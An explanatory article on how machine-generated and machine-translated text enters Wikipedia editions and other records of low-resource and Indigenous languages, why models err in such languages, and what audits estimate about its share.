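# Machine-generated text in the records of low-resource and Indigenous languages

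## How does machine-made text get into the records of a small language?

Wikipedias, dictionaries, textbooks and archives in many smaller languages contain text that software wrote or translated and that no competent speaker corrected. The people who add it often mean well, but often cannot read what they publish. This text contaminates a record when readers or software developers assume the record is in speakers' own words.

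Wikipedia is a large part of the answer. Each language edition is a separate site with its own articles, editors and rules, and Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25* counted 342 of them in late 2025. Volunteers who patrol the English edition don't routinely check the Inuktitut one. Yet software developers rely on the small editions too, because they have few other sources of text in those languages. *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (Alshahrani, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) describes Wikipedia articles as standard training material, especially for low-resource languages.

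### Why a language has so little text

Researchers call a language low-resource when it has little digital text or little annotated data, meaning text or recordings that people have labelled for computers to use. Quechua, for example, is low-resource even though millions of people speak it.

*The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a close reading of 150 research papers on such languages, finds four factors behind the label "low-resource": politics and money, the supply of people and devices, the stock of linguistic descriptions, data and software, and how much say a community has over its own language technology. These factors are causally linked, and for many Indigenous languages the first cause was government policy. Until 1948, US federal policy was to force Indigenous children to assimilate and punish them for speaking their languages. Today around 2,000 of the 300,000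 people of the Cherokee Nation speak Cherokee. But a shortage of data is a poor guide to whether a language is healthy. Kalaallisut, the language of Greenland, is in the same class as Cherokee for available data, yet it has about 50,000 speakers, has official status and is used in schools.

The pattern sometimes continued after independence. Kenya kept English for formal business and made Kiswahili the national language, so most of the country's digital text is in those two. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) describes a more general pattern in which official languages serve an educated elite, while widely spoken Indigenous languages lose their place in formal communication and less of them reaches the internet. People also write less online in a language they can't easily type. *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?*, a white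 paper from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), estimates that over 6,000 of the 7,000-plus living languages lack support across mainstream devices, browsers and applications.

Researchers gather available text into a corpus, a collection used for research or for training a model. An institution that has to publish in the language can supply a good corpus. *The Nunavut Hansard Inuktitut–English Parallel Corpus 3.0 with Preliminary Machine Translation Results* (Joanis, Knowles and colleagues, 2020) describes about 1.3 million matched pairs of Inuktitut and English sentences from the 1999 to 2017 proceedings of the legislature of Nunavut, in Arctic Canada.

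Machine translation means any translation by software, and the software commonly learns from pairs like these. Training adjusts the system until it can turn the sentences on one side into something close to the sentences on the other. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, trains on all kinds of text and learns to predict the next word or piece of a word. It can also translate, and it can produce a whole article from just a title.

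### Templates, translations and inventions

The oldest machine text on Wikipedia is the template article. Somebody writes a few fixed sentences, such as "X is a river in Y", and a script fills in names and figures from a database thousands of times. Reeves and Simperl (2025), in *Machines in the Margins*, trace the practice to the first Wikipedia bot, which made articles from US census results. The linguist Sverker Johansson's program Lsjbot has made so many articles in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, that the Cebuano edition now has more articles than any except the English. The quality of the language in a template article depends heavily on who wrote the template. A competent speaker can get the fixed sentences right in every article at once, but a mistake in one of them is also repeated in every article.

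Unreviewed machine translation starts from something a person wrote in another language. The software may get the grammar wrong or choose the wrong word, but anyone who reads both languages can compare the translation with the original.

When a user asks a language model for an article about a village or a ceremony, the model writes plausible-looking text with no original to translate from. It can get both the facts and the language wrong, so a checker has to know the subject as well as the language. That is a lot to ask of volunteers, and for some local subjects very few people could do it.

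In practice the categories overlap. Alshahrani and colleagues report that a few registered users of the Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia combined simple templates with Google Translate to turn more than a million English articles into Arabic, without checking for errors. One account had created 1,436,430 articles by March 2024. It was an ordinary user account, not a declared bot, so a count by type of creator classifies the edition as 100% human-made.

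Language models can also add material that isn't in the source when they translate. Holwerda (2026), in *“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia*, quotes a report by the news site 404 Media that Wikipedia editors had restricted a number of paid contributors who were using AI to translate existing articles. The editors had found errors that the AI had introduced into the translations.

People can also add bad text to a small language's records without a machine. In the best-known case, *The Guardian* and other papers reported in 2020 that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written a large share of the articles on the Scots Wikipedia. The effect on readers is much the same as with bad machine text. The main difference is that a machine can produce such text faster than the teenager, who took years.

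Machine translation into a small language is not bad in itself, but it causes problems when people who can't judge the output publish it. Up Here, a magazine about Canada's north, describes a woman who was about to have a tooth removed at a Quebec dental office, where the after-care information was in French. Microsoft's translator turned a photo of it into Inuktitut, and she understood it perfectly. She could judge the output, and she was using it for her own care rather than adding it to an encyclopedia.

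### The routes in

The simplest way is to paste in a machine translation, which takes minutes. A volunteer copies an English Wikipedia article into a translation website, picks a language from the menu, and pastes the output into a new page on that language's edition. The volunteer doesn't need to be able to read the language. The website does have to offer it, but translation websites now offer more languages than they used to. Google added Inuktut, a broad term for the languages and dialects of the Inuit, in 2024. According to WhatsYourTech.ca's *Humans and machines help Google learn Inuktut* (2024), it was the first First Nation, Métis or Inuit language on the service. A chatbot has no such menu and will usually return some text for any language the user names.

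Content Translation is Wikipedia's built-in tool for the same job, with more safeguards. A team at the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, developed it in 2014. The tool shows the source article beside the draft, offers a machine translation of each paragraph where one is available, and leaves the user to correct it before publishing. By November 2021 people had used it to create a million articles, at a rate of one every three minutes, according to a piece celebrating the milestone (Ozurumba, 2021). Editors deleted those articles less often than articles written from scratch. That is reassuring for a busy edition, but in a small one a low deletion rate could just as well mean that nobody has checked the articles.

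The tool also measures how much of the machine's output the user has left unchanged, and can block publication above a limit that developers set for each language. A ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator, their public task tracker, lists a change for Indonesian that blocks publication when more than 40% of the whole text is unmodified. When an editor reported problems there, the reply was that switching machine translation off would also hurt people who used it well. That seems fair, but the limit measures only how much a user has changed, not whether the changes are correct, so someone who knows no Indonesian could get under it by swapping words at random.

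Content Translation leaves a tag in the page's history, so researchers can find its articles later. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) used the tag, together with signs of bot activity, to flag 41.5% of the Swahili articles it audited. The tag doesn't reliably identify unreviewed text, because a speaker may have carefully corrected a tagged article, and a translation pasted into the page has no tag.

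Outside Wikipedia, the motive is more often money. For *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) assembled 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages and examined what kinds of sentences appear in many languages. They searched the web for the sources of 100 such sentences in English, chosen at random from the category of conversation and opinion. The vast majority came from articles that take little effort or expertise to write, on topics such as six tips for new boat owners, how to be taken more seriously at work, and deciding to be happy. The English showed no signs of being a translation. The researchers concluded that these pages start out in English and are machine-translated into many other languages, probably to earn advertising revenue. The sample is small, and the researchers inferred the motive from what the pages look like.

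The process is fairly easy to reconstruct. A site owner installs a translation plug-in, which copies each page into dozens of languages. Adding a language costs almost nothing, so a handful of visitors can bring in enough money to cover it. Common Crawl, a project that copies large parts of the public web for anyone to reuse, then collects the pages, and a program sorts the sentences by language, which puts the tips for boat owners into a small language's corpus. This account fits what the builders of Paracrawl, another web collection, told Thompson and colleagues. In low-resource languages that popular translation systems cover, simple rules against common plug-ins removed most of the translated text Paracrawl had scraped. Languages that no translation system covers should be largely unaffected by this process.

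Machine-made text can enter shops and libraries through print-on-demand books. The printer makes a copy only when a customer orders one, so the seller needs no stock or publisher, and no editor has to read the manuscript. Someone can generate a phrasebook or dictionary with a language model, upload it with a cover, and put it on sale within a day. Fraudulent language books have reached buyers this way. A learner who buys one is unlikely to know enough of the language to spot the problem.

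### Why small editions can't absorb it

Suppose a Wikipedia edition has 1,000 articles, all written by speakers, and gains 250 unreviewed machine-generated articles a year. After one year a fifth of the edition is machine-generated (250 of 1,250), and after four years half of it is (1,000 of 2,000). If speakers also add 50 articles a year, it reaches half after five years instead of four. The English edition has around 7 million articles, so 250 machine-generated articles would be about one in 28,000.

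Correction is slow by comparison. If a speaker needs an hour to correct an article, the 250 articles from one year would take more than six weeks of full-time work. At the same pace, the 1.4 million articles from the single Egyptian Arabic account would take one person about 700 years.

Large Wikipedia editions cope with machine-made text because they have many editors. Wikipedia counts anyone with an account who has made an edit in the past 30 days as an active user. By Pew Research Center's figures, the English edition has about 270,000 active users, or one for every 26 articles. The Cebuano edition has 245, or one for roughly every 25,000 articles. These ratios are crude, since an active user may only correct punctuation, but they differ by a factor of about a thousand.

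Yuet Man Lee, a Canadian teacher who had edited the English Wikipedia for years, machine-translated several articles into Inuktitut, expecting that others might correct them. Lee told *MIT Technology Review* in 2025 that nobody did. The expectation would have been reasonable on the English Wikipedia, where people often post rough drafts and strangers tidy them up. Correcting an Inuktitut article takes someone who reads the language, edits Wikipedia and happens to open that page. Nearly 40,000 Inuit in Canada speak Inuktut, but very few of them edit Wikipedia. We can't tell from one person's account how many other editors have done the same, but it does show that an experienced contributor with good intentions can leave behind text that nobody is going to fix.

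## Why do machines make so many mistakes in small languages?

Most of the mistakes machines make in small languages seem to start with a shortage of examples of each word. A language model predicts the next word by rating how likely each candidate is. *Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023) gives the example "I was a bad student, I used to skip", after which a model would rate "class" as likely, "rope" as unlikely and "clamoring" as close to impossible. Those ratings are reliable only for words that appear often in the training text, and in a small language few words do. Mislabelled text, unsettled spelling and long, intricate words all make the shortage worse.

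### Too little text, and some of it in the wrong language

About 90% of the text in Common Crawl is in twenty languages, according to *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Microsoft project to adapt models to more languages. *BYOL* sorts languages into four tiers by how many words they have in FineWeb2, a cleaned-up selection of web text. Languages in the top tier have more than 100 billion words each, while those in the bottom tier have at most 5 million, about as much as fifty long novels. A model that learns a language from so little text produces unintelligible output. *The Ethical Question* estimates that Indigenous languages typically have between zero and a couple of million words, citing a survey of text in the Sámi languages of northern Europe.

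More training text helps a lot, especially with writing. Zamir and colleagues further trained Gemma 3, a small Google model, on a mixture of Māori web text, English text machine-translated into Māori, and ordinary English. They scored its translations from 0 to 100 by how closely they matched a human translation. The score rose from 21 to 50 for translation into Māori and from 37 to 50 for translation out of Māori. Writing probably improved more because a model reading Māori can guess an unfamiliar word from its neighbours and then answer in English, but to write Māori it has to produce the word itself.

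Some of the text that developers have for a small language is actually in another language, because the programs that sort web text by language make mistakes. Even a very accurate program can fill a small language's collection with errors. Suppose it mistakes one English sentence in 10,000 for Lombard, a language of northern Italy. In a crawl with a billion English sentences, it would label 100,000 of them as Lombard. If the crawl has only 50,000 real Lombard sentences, two thirds of the sentences labeled Lombard would be English.

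Real collections can be worse than that. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (2026), a study of Lombard text, cites a 2022 audit of sentence pairs from Wikipedia in which only 12% of the English–Lombard pairs were usable, correct translations. A 2024 audit of three collections found that 12.8% of the Lombard data was correct. Some of the errors were text in the wrong language, but many pairs matched a sentence with the wrong translation. *AfroScope* (2026), which covers African languages, cites a 2020 finding that widely used word data for some languages consisted largely of words from other languages. Machine-generated text already on the web adds more errors.

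### Borrowed words and unsettled spelling

Developers usually train one model on many languages, hoping that patterns from the larger ones will carry over to the smaller ones. This often works, but unwanted patterns carry over too. Nicholas and Bhatia suggest that a model might link "dove" with peace in every language, although the Basque word for dove, *uso*, can be an insult.

Models carry whole words over most easily between neighbouring languages. Tulu, a language of southwestern India, has a much larger relative in Kannada. *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1. Kannada words in the Tulu were enough of a problem that the researchers listed prohibited ones and counted the answers that contained any. ChatGPT has also produced Finnish words, as well as invented ones, when writing Inari Saami, a distant relative of Finnish with a few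 hundred speakers in northern Finland. OpenAI regularly replaces the model behind ChatGPT, so such examples hold only for the version tested.

Inconsistent spelling makes the shortage of text worse. If writers spell a word in three ways, a model gets three rare words instead of one fairly common one. Inuktitut has two official scripts, Latin letters and symbols called syllabics, and the same word has no characters in common between them.

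People often type Indian languages in Latin letters without standard spelling, so these languages give some idea of how inconsistent spelling affects machine-generated text. For *IndicTalk* (2026), native or highly proficient speakers rated machine-generated conversations in nine languages, in the usual script and in Latin letters. The Latin versions scored lower in eight of the nine. Kannada dropped from 4.3 out of 5 to 3.0, while Hindi, the exception, rose from 4.0 to 4.4. Spelling may not be the only reason, and the raters saw just ten conversations in each version.

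### Words as long as sentences

In Inuktitut and Greenlandic, a single word can do the work of an English sentence. Roest (2020), in *Morphological Segmentation of Polysynthetic Languages for Neural Machine Translation*, gives the Inuktitut example *umiqanngittuq*, "he doesn't have a beard". It has four parts:

- *umik*, "beard"
- *qaq*, "have"
- *nngit*, "not"
- *tuq*, an ending that here stands for "he"

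The parts also change when they are joined. Both *qaq* and *nngit* delete a consonant directly before them, so *umik* loses its *k*, *qaq* loses its second *q*, and the result is *umi-qa-nngit-tuq*.

Speakers can build a huge number of words this way, so each one is rare. Roest counted the words in the Nunavut legislature's proceedings, which have the same content in English and Inuktitut. The English side has about 17.3 million words but only 50,000 different ones, so each appears about 350 times on average. The Inuktitut side has 8.1 million words and 1.5 million different ones, so each appears about five times on average. A system that treated every word as a separate unit would have very little to learn from.

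Models get around this with a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into smaller pieces called tokens. One common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single letters. It finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a body of text, joins them into a new piece, and repeats this, often thousands of times. It then applies the same joins to any new word. The joins are based only on frequency, not on meaning.

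The word *nunavummi* means "in Nunavut". A linguist divides it into *nunavum* and *mi*, where *mi* means "in" and the final *t* of Nunavut has become an *m* to match the *m* in *mi*. Roest's tokenizer split it into *nunavu* and *mmi*. Roest attributes this kind of error to letters that often appear before a common ending, which the tokenizer treats as part of the ending. The model then has to learn from little text that *mmi* and *mi* mean the same thing.

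Roest compared several methods on about 1,100 Inuktitut words that people had divided by hand. The most accurate version of byte-pair encoding divided 17.5% of them entirely correctly. A program with hand-written grammar rules got 68% right, although it gave no answer for about one word in nine. The byte-pair tokenizers came from a 2020 translation system and had learned from Inuktitut text. A current chatbot's tokenizer, which developers build mainly from larger languages, would probably cut Inuktitut words into more pieces.

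In *Tokenization on Trial*, Ploeger, Saucedo and colleagues (2025) tested whether cutting Kalaallisut (Greenlandic) words in the right places improves translation. They matched about 42,000 passages of Greenlandic law with their Danish versions and trained a separate translation system for each way of cutting the Kalaallisut words. Among the methods they compared, byte-pair encoding builds pieces up from letters, while Unigram starts with a large stock of pieces and discards the less useful ones. Morfessor and FlatCat use statistics rather than a dictionary to look for meaningful word parts.

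| Method | Agreement with real word parts | Translation into Kalaallisut | Translation into Danish |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No cutting | – | 44.6 | 61.5 |
| Byte-pair encoding | 11.6 | 56.4 | 64.2 |
| Unigram | 33.9 | 61.4 | 58.9 |
| Morfessor | 31.3 | 56.7 | 58.3 |
| FlatCat | 29.5 | 63.2 | 57.0 |

All the scores range from 0 to 100, and the translation scores measure how many short sequences of letters match a human translation. Scores can be compared between methods within a column, but not between the two translation directions.

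Splitting words into parts clearly helped with translation into Kalaallisut. Without it, 14.3% of the words in the test were unknown to the system, compared with less than 0.3% with any of the four methods. The other results are mixed. Byte-pair encoding was by far the worst at finding real word parts but gave the best translations into Danish, where the other three methods scored lower than no splitting. The best method for translation into Kalaallisut depends on the measure, because a stricter one based on whole words puts Unigram slightly ahead of FlatCat.

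So bad cuts are at most part of the explanation. The study used small systems and only legal text, and no Greenlandic speakers judged the results, so it can't settle the matter for large language models.

Even a correctly divided word can be hard to translate. The Greenlandic word *aallarnerami* can mean "my departure", "his or her departure" or "when he or she began", among other things. *Solving translational problems through constraint grammar* reports an average of 2.75 possible readings per word in one Greenlandic book. English has separate words for "my" and "her", so the software has to choose between them, and the clue may be several sentences earlier.

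Some earlier tokenizers could not represent unfamiliar scripts. The tokenizer of mBART-50, a multilingual translation model, had a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, or pieces of text, but no Inuktitut syllabics. *Extending the Subwording Model of Multilingual Pretrained Models for New Languages* (2022) explains that most of an Inuktitut sentence would therefore reach the model as "unknown". Many newer tokenizers can fall back on bytes, the units in which computers store characters, and *Inherited Weights* (2026) notes that these tokenizers never produce an unknown token. However, they can split text into a great many tiny tokens. With the tokenizer of GPT-2 and GPT-3, a sentence in Shan, a language of Myanmar, took 19 times as many tokens as the same sentence in English, according to *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026).

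Tokenization has been improving. *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 2023 tokenizer used 3.1 tokens per word for Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria, and that its 2024 tokenizer uses 2.3. English takes 1.2.

### Why the wrong words look right

A model writes one token at a time, without checking the finished word in a dictionary. In English, the right continuation is usually much more probable than the others. In a small language, the probability may be split among a piece of the right word, a piece of a related language's word and a common ending. The model still picks one and continues. The result tends to have the right letters in plausible places, because a model can learn spelling patterns from far less text than a vocabulary requires.

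ALTLab's *AI* (2024) describes false Plains Cree that contains some real Cree words but lacks Cree grammar. An English equivalent might be "The farmers brought in the gathrest in August." An English speaker would notice immediately that "gathrest" isn't a word, but someone who knows no English would see familiar-looking letters, a capital at the start and a full stop at the end.

Some direct evidence suggests that missing vocabulary is a large part of the problem. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026) measured how many of the words that models produced were not in the requested language. With a plain request, the share was under 3% in the better-resourced languages tested, such as Indonesian, but 84% in Hitu, a language of eastern Indonesia. Giving the models a few examples lowered the Hitu share to 61%, and supplying suitable words from a list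 compiled by people lowered it to 6%. In Acehnese, also spoken in Indonesia, the word lists cut the share from 32% to 6%. A text made up entirely of real words can still have bad grammar.

A model can also choose a real word with the wrong meaning. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2025 that Google Translate translated the Fulfulde word for January as "June", while ChatGPT gave August or September. The programs' translations of the word for "harvest" included "fever" and "well-being". Fulfulde has millions of speakers across West Africa, many of them farmers and herders, who would notice these mistakes at once. An English speaker who doesn't know Fulfulde would have no reason to doubt these answers, since each is a real English word.

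The length of an answer is no guide to its quality. In *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026), GPT-4o Mini returned a text of usable length for every prompt in Hausa and in Fongbe, a language of Benin with much less text online than Hausa. Gemini did so for 72% of the Hausa prompts and only 35% of the Fongbe ones. A user who gets a very short answer can at least suspect that something is wrong.

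To compare translation systems for languages that have no test material, Zamir and colleagues translate the systems' output back into English. This can show that a system is bad, but not that its output is good, because software that uses the same wrong word for "harvest" in both directions will still return the original English.

### Which languages can models write now?

Models can write several of the larger Indian languages acceptably but still fail in many of the smallest languages. In the usual scripts, average scores for the *IndicTalk* conversations ranged from 3.6 out of 5 for Odia to 4.4 for Marathi. These languages each have tens of millions of speakers, so they are small only compared with English.

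Models can do poorly even in a language with many speakers, such as Igbo, which has tens of millions in Nigeria. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tested eight models. People graded 1,415 answers, giving up to 2 points each for accuracy, cultural detail, quality of the Igbo and suitability to the situation. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 4.3 out of 8. The score reflects knowledge as well as command of Igbo, and the model dates from early 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

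Automatic scores are least trustworthy where speakers are hardest to find, which limits their use as a substitute for human ratings. In a test of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, native speakers rated the output of several language models, and so did other language models. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) reports that the scores from the language models were bunched together, sometimes ranked the output in a different order from the speakers' scores, and were not sensitive enough to fluency in Bashkir.

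The same problem shows up with much newer models. *The Invisible Gap* (November 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had the best automatic scores for writing Hindi, Telugu and Kannada in Latin letters, but native speakers disagreed with those scores. There was only one speaker per language, so the result is more a reason to be cautious about the scores than a measurement of the models.

Māori and Chichewa, a major language of Malawi, fall somewhere in the middle. The models that Zamir and colleagues adapted beat larger general-purpose ones on many tests, but software had translated most of those tests into the two languages, and GPT-5 judged the models' answers against each other. Māori and Chichewa speakers would need to assess whether the writing is acceptable.

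For Inuktitut, the same team built a system that translates a question into English, has a model answer it, and translates the answer back. This improved accuracy on test questions by about 14% over using the model directly in Inuktitut. The quality of the Inuktitut a reader sees therefore depends on the translation software, however good the model's English answer was.

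## How much of the small-language Wikipedias is machine-made?

Nobody has a reliable figure for the small-language Wikipedias as a whole. Estimates for particular editions run from about 40% to 99%, partly because some count every article that a bot created, whatever its quality, while others count uncorrected translations or near-identical pages. The same edition can have a much higher share on one measure than on another. Reeves and Simperl found that most studies of automatic article-writing look only at English, so there is little research to draw on.

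Ideally, fluent speakers would check a random sample of pages in each edition. Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, judged this too costly for more than 340 editions and some 65 million articles. Existing estimates rely on shortcuts, each of which misses something.

### Cebuano, the easy case

The Cebuano edition is the easiest to measure because Sverker Johansson ran Lsjbot from a labelled bot account and Wikipedia records who created each page. The edition had about 30,000 articles at the end of 2012, when Lsjbot began adding articles. It passed one million in July 2014 and five million in August 2017. By the end of 2015, bots had created about 99% of the articles. In a July 2015 count, 96% of the articles were about species and other living things.

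By 2020, Lsjbot was only doing maintenance on the Cebuano edition, according to Vice's *The World's Second Largest Wikipedia Is Written Almost Entirely by One Bot*. Johansson told Vice that opinions had "shifted" among Swedish editors, and that editors of the Waray edition, in another Philippine language, could not agree whether to allow automatic articles.

The Cebuano edition reached six million articles in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, and has grown by only about 2% since. It is therefore poor evidence of how language models are affecting Wikipedia now.

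The 99% figure also doesn't measure the quality of the Cebuano. Johansson isn't fluent in the language, though his wife is a native speaker, and users have found grammatical or factual errors in many of the bot's pages. Even so, a three-sentence article giving a beetle's name, family and discoverer can be correct, if dull. The bigger problem is that most of the six million articles repeat a small stock of sentences, so they are a poor sample of how people write Cebuano.

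### What readers of the languages report

Unreviewed translations are harder to count than template articles, because there is often no bot account to look up. The best-known figures come from journalist Jacob Judah's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (MIT Technology Review, 2025). Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles there were uncorrected machine translations.

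These volunteers know the languages and the editions better than most researchers do, but their figures are estimates, not counts. The figures could be too high, because people who repair bad translations see more of them than someone opening pages at random would, or too low, because volunteers may miss the better machine translations. The estimates are good evidence that the problem is large in those four editions, but they don't show whether the share is closer to 40% or 60%, or whether other African-language editions are similar.

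In its own audit of the Inuktitut Wikipedia, MIT Technology Review found machine-translated portions in more than two-thirds of the pages that were longer than a few sentences. The share for the whole edition could be very different, because this figure leaves out the shorter pages. In a hypothetical edition with 500 pages, of which 200 are long enough to count, two-thirds of the long pages is about 133. If none of the 300 short pages contained machine translation, the share for the whole edition would be 27%, and if all of them did, it would be 87%. The share of the text that is machine-translated would be lower than the share of pages, since a page counts even if a person wrote most of it.

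A scholar of Hawaiian told the magazine that about 35% of the words on some pages of the Hawaiian edition were incomprehensible. This is closer to what readers care about than any count of bots or tags, because the rest of such a page is unlikely to be much use. But the figure covers only some pages, so it doesn't show how much of the whole edition is affected, and people who know little Hawaiian could also have written incomprehensible words.

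### Tags and bot names in Swahili

The 41.5% figure for Swahili comes from a study with another purpose. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion*, from August 2026, compared how 20 language editions describe 150 concepts, such as karma, censorship and the chemical elements. Bots and translations could make editions look more alike than they are, so the study also checked where the articles came from. It flagged an article if any of these applied:

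- The page history had a Content Translation tag.
- The username of the account that created it ended in "bot".
- Accounts with such names were more than half of the editors in the last 30 revisions.

The Swahili edition had usable articles on 106 of the 150 concepts, and the study flagged 44 of those articles (42%). The rates for Hindi and Vietnamese were 15% and 13%, and most European editions were at 7% or below. The European rates are less reliable because the audit covered only 15 articles per edition, except in Swahili, Hindi, Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian, where it covered every usable article. One flagged article out of 15 is 6.7%, so a rate of 7% or below means the study flagged at most one article in that edition.

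The 106 Swahili articles are not a random sample either. They cover general concepts found in most large encyclopedias, and the study left out very short articles. Articles on villages, footballers and plants, which make up much of many editions, are mostly missing. Even if the sample were random, the usual margin of error would put the true share anywhere from about 32% to 51%.

The flags can also be wrong about individual articles. The Content Translation tag is known to cover corrected translations and miss pasted ones, and the flags also miss translations made before Content Translation existed. The rule about recent editors could flag an article that a Swahili speaker wrote in full if several bots later fixed its links. The audit therefore shows that bots and translation software were involved in much of this part of the Swahili edition, but it can't show how much of the Swahili is bad,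 because nobody rated it.

### Filtering every edition at once

Tatariya and colleagues took a very different approach, which needs no speakers and no information about who wrote what. Developers usually clean web text before training a model on it, but they tend to trust Wikipedia. The researchers ran standard cleaning steps on every edition except the English one, reasoning that if the steps removed a lot of an edition, its text can't have been very good.

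| Step | Articles removed | Characters removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Script filtering | 0.01% | 3.33% |
| Exact-match removal | 1% | 0.16% |
| Near-duplicate removal (MinHash) | 28.33% | 8.18% |
| All three | 29.36% | 11.68% |

Script filtering deletes characters outside an edition's official scripts. It removes a fair amount of text but almost no whole articles, since most pages have some text in the right script. The article on Alexander Fleming in Assamese, a language of northeastern India, was mostly a direct copy of the English one. Tatariya and colleagues link such pages to translation tools that leave whole passages untranslated. Most of the removed characters came from low-resource or extinct languages, including Cherokee and Cree. Many were harmless, such as names in Latin letters or badly formatted links.

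Exact-match removal filters out articles that have different titles but identical text. In Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana, 48 pages about different places had the same text. This step removed almost 60% of the Yorùbá edition's 33,819 articles. Many of the removed articles contained only the word *Ìtọ́kasí* ("Reference"), a heading with nothing under it, so they inflate the article count without exposing readers to bad Yorùbá.

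Near-duplicate removal did most of the work. It catches pages like those on the regions of the Philippines in Pangasinan, another Philippine language, which repeat the same sentences with a new name, population and area. MinHash, the method the researchers used, treats each article as a set of short pieces of text. The similarity of two articles, A and B, is the number of pieces they share divided by the number of different pieces in the two together:

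J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If articles A and B each have 100 distinct pieces and share 92 of them, they have 108 distinct pieces between them, and their similarity is 92/108, or just over 0.85. Tatariya and colleagues set their limit at 0.85, so they would remove one of the two articles.

Comparing every pair of articles in the Cebuano edition this way would take about 18 trillion comparisons. MinHash avoids this by using a formula to turn each piece into a random-looking number and keeping only the smallest number for each article. Across two articles, every piece is equally likely to produce the smallest number, and the articles' smallest numbers match only if that piece appears in both. The chance of a match therefore equals the articles' similarity. Using 100 formulas gives each article a list of 100 numbers, and the share of positions where two lists match estimates the similarity.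 The program then needs to compare only articles whose lists match in some stretch.

This step removed 80% of the 6.1 million Cebuano articles, 58% of the 1.3 million Vietnamese ones, 47% of the 2.6 million Swedish ones and 35% of the 2.1 million Dutch ones, or about 7.6 million articles in total. If there are roughly 58 million articles outside the English edition, the step removed about 16 million in all, and these four editions account for nearly half of them. Three of the four are in languages with plenty of text. The overall 29% therefore mostly reflects how much bots wrote in a few very large editions, and is a poor guide to a typical small one.

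The Vietnamese figures also show how much the choice of articles matters. The concept audit flagged 13% of its Vietnamese articles, while MinHash removed 58% of the edition. Both figures can be right, because people tend to write the articles on concepts such as democracy and DNA, while bots make long series of short articles on subjects similar to each other.

### How well do the filters find machine text?

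The filters find template articles fairly well. Tatariya and colleagues compared the filters' results with Alshahrani and colleagues' estimates of how much of each edition bots had created. Editions with more bot articles tended to lose more to near-duplicate removal (the correlation was 0.63, where 1 is perfect). The filters may even do better than the account records for Egyptian Arabic. They put that edition in the second-worst of four quality groups, while the account records class it as entirely human-made.

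These filters still miss many articles made from templates. If bots created 99% of the Cebuano edition, people created at most about 60,000 of its articles. Yet about 1.2 million articles were left after the filter removed 80%, so more than a million bot articles must have got through. Some of these are the one copy that this kind of filter normally keeps from each group of similar articles. Others may be so short that a new name and a few new figures change more than 15% of the text.

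To form the four groups, which they call tiers, the researchers described each edition by two numbers: the percentage of articles left after filtering and the percentage of characters left. They then used k-means clustering, which places four centres among the points, assigns each edition to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its editions, and repeats until little changes. They ran this several times and inspected the results by hand before settling on a grouping. Tier 1 lost the least text. Some of the editions in each tier are:

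- **Tier 1:** Igbo, Fulfulde, Greenlandic, Scots
- **Tier 2:** Swahili, Inuktitut, Arabic
- **Tier 3:** Yorùbá, Hawaiian, Cherokee, Swedish
- **Tier 4:** Cebuano, Waray, Māori

The amount of data in a language turned out to be a poor guide to its tier. Arabic missed the top tier because near-duplicate removal cut 15% of its articles, while 113 editions in the languages with the least data reached it. Tatariya and colleagues infer that dedicated communities look after those editions. That is probably true of some, but an edition can also reach the top tier because nobody ever ran a template bot there.

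Editions in Tier 1, the top tier, can also contain little text. Half of the articles in the Fulfulde edition have 43 words or fewer, and half of those in the edition in Bambara, a major language of Mali, have 16 or fewer. Articles in the higher tiers tend to be longer and more varied on average, but a bot can easily meet some of the researchers' other signs of quality. The Cebuano edition, for example, scores well for the share of lines that end in punctuation because its templates include full stops.

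### Mistranslations that pass the filters

The filters detect repetition and foreign letters, and a bad translation may contain neither. In one edition of 1,000 articles, a fluent speaker might have used a good template to write 800 articles about villages. In another edition of the same size, someone who can't read the language might have pasted in machine translations of 1,000 different English articles. Removing near-duplicates would delete most of the correct village articles but probably none of the bad translations, so the second edition would end up in Tier 1.

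Tatariya and colleagues acknowledge that even untranslated English can get through in the many small languages that use the Latin alphabet. They tried a program that identifies languages, but it removed too much genuine text in some creoles and pidgins, such as Naija (Nigerian Pidgin), which shares many words with English.

Creoles also provide the best real test of the tiers. A creole is a language that grew out of contact between speakers of several others, often under colonial rule. *CreoleVal* (Lent, Tatariya and colleagues, 2024) used Wikipedia text to build test material in Bislama, Chavacano, Jamaican Patois and Tok Pisin. Because articles in low-resource editions are often poor, speakers of the creoles helped. According to Tatariya and colleagues' summary of that work, sentences from the creole editions were often incomprehensible to speakers and needed correcting by hand. Yet the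 filters put Bislama and Jamaican Patois in Tier 1, Tok Pisin in Tier 2 and only Chavacano as low as Tier 3. The summary doesn't separate the four languages, so the worst sentences may have come mainly from Chavacano. It's also unclear how many were machine-made. Still, readers probably can't judge from an edition's tier whether its articles make sense.

The Inuktitut Wikipedia supports the same conclusion. It is in Tier 2, although MIT Technology Review found machine translation in most of its longer pages. The Greenlandic and Scots Wikipedias have well-known problems, but they are less useful as tests because editors had already deleted or corrected a lot of text in both.

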